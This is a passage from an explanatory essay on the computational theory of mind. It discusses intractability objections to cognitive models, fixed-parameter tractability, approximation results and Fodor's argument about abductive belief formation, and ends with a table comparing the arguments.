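One remedy is to restrict the problems that a theory covers. In *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, van Rooij, Evans and colleagues examine a theory of how people find analogies and look for the features that make a problem hard. In the belief example, suppose that the 60 statements fall into six groups of ten, and that statements in different groups have no bearing on one another. Checking each group separately means checking 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 combinations, which takes 0.6 seconds instead of 3.7 million years. The work still grows exponentially with the size of a group, but it stays manageable if the groups are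 small. Problems like this are called fixed-parameter tractable. The theorist then has to show that the groups in people's heads are small, which experiments can test.

It may therefore be too strict to require that the computations in a theory of the mind be fast in every case. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews evidence on how people learn categories, understand sentences and reason about other people. In several cases the strict condition fails and the fixed-parameter version succeeds. In one case of social reasoning, the problems people found hardest weren't the hardest mathematically.

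### Do people approximate?

Settling for a rough answer instead of an exact one sometimes avoids intractability, but approximation can be intractable too. Suppose each of your beliefs has the form "at least one of these three things is so". If you guess true or false at random for everything, you will make seven eighths of the beliefs true on average. Johan Håstad proved around 2000 that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed improvement on seven eighths, even when all the beliefs could be true together. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating the probabilities in a Bayesian network, a standard way of representing uncertain beliefs, is also NP-hard in general.

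These results concern guarantees over all cases, so a shortcut may still work on the cases people meet. But a theorist who gives this reply has to say which cases those are and how close people get to the rational answer. Without those details, the claim that people approximate it can't be checked for tractability.

Another reply is that people only behave *as if* they made the rational calculation. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) argue, in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations*, that whether this solves the problem depends on what "as if" means. If people's answers always match those of the intractable function, their brains somehow compute that function, and the intractability result applies to every method of computing it. If the answers match only sometimes, the theory has to specify when.

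Others suggest that natural selection may have given us a set of simple rules of thumb, many specialised mechanisms, or strategies that make the best use of limited resources. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that all three proposals only move the difficulty, because finding the right mechanisms would have been an intractable problem for evolution.

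### Fodor on finding the best explanation

Fodor did more than almost anyone to defend the classical version of CTM, but in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) he argued that it can't explain how people decide what to believe. His argument has four steps:

1. People often form beliefs by *abduction*, which means inferring whatever best explains what they know.
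2. Which explanation is best depends on the person's beliefs as a whole. Any belief might turn out to be relevant, and how much a new idea simplifies or complicates matters depends on the rest.
3. A classical computation responds only to the local structure of the symbols it is working on.
4. So a classical mind would have to go through all its beliefs each time, which would take too long.

Fodor's example is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. It complicates your plans if you meant to sail to Chicago, but not if you meant to drive. The thought has the same structure in both cases, so its structure can't determine how much it complicates your plans.

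The first two steps may exaggerate what people do. Fodor modelled everyday belief on science, where a discovery in one field can overturn a theory in another. But this takes many scientists years of work. Someone wondering why the pavement is wet usually thinks of rain and perhaps a street cleaner, and often overlooks something relevant. Still, people sometimes make a useful connection between distant subjects, and a theory has to explain how the right memory comes to mind among so many.

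The third step is true of each operation but not of a whole computation. A machine can determine whether a list of numbers has an even total, which is a property of the whole list, by reading one number at a time and storing only whether the total so far is odd or even. Fodor accepted that computations can determine global properties this way, so the argument depends on the fourth step.

Checking every belief need not be slow. At 10,000 beliefs a second, checking a million takes 100 seconds, and a thousand parallel searches dividing the work would take a tenth of a second. But if finding the best explanation means comparing every *combination* of beliefs, the time required grows exponentially with the number of beliefs. Fodor never defined simplicity or relevance precisely enough for anyone to prove which kind of search is needed.

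He also considered shortcuts, but objected that choosing the right one is itself a problem of finding the best explanation. That doesn't follow if simple cues trigger the shortcuts. A mind that worked this way would sometimes choose badly, as people do.

Neural networks offer a different way around the third step, since everything a network has learned can affect its response at once. Fodor thought they would do worse, because a single belief has to matter a lot in one context and very little in another, and he didn't see how a network with fixed connections could allow for that. Today's language models remove that obstacle in principle by recalculating how much each word affects the others for every text they process, but this doesn't show that brains do anything similar.

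### Which theories the arguments reach

| Argument | What it would refute | How well it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | Every computational theory of mathematical thought | It fails, because nobody has shown that we can know we are consistent |
| Intractability | A particular model, for the range of problems it claims to cover | It succeeds where there is a proof, unless the modeller can restrict the problems |
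| Fodor on abduction | Classical theories of how people settle on beliefs | Undecided, because nobody has defined the computation |

Of the three arguments, only the first is aimed at CTM in general. An intractability proof does not refute the general theory, since some easier computation might explain the same behaviour. Fodor himself still thought that computation explains perception and the understanding of sentences.

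Intractability results can even help test the general theory, because they give its supporters an independent reason to exclude some models before collecting data. As in the earlier example of the ten models, a good fit is then stronger evidence for the theory.
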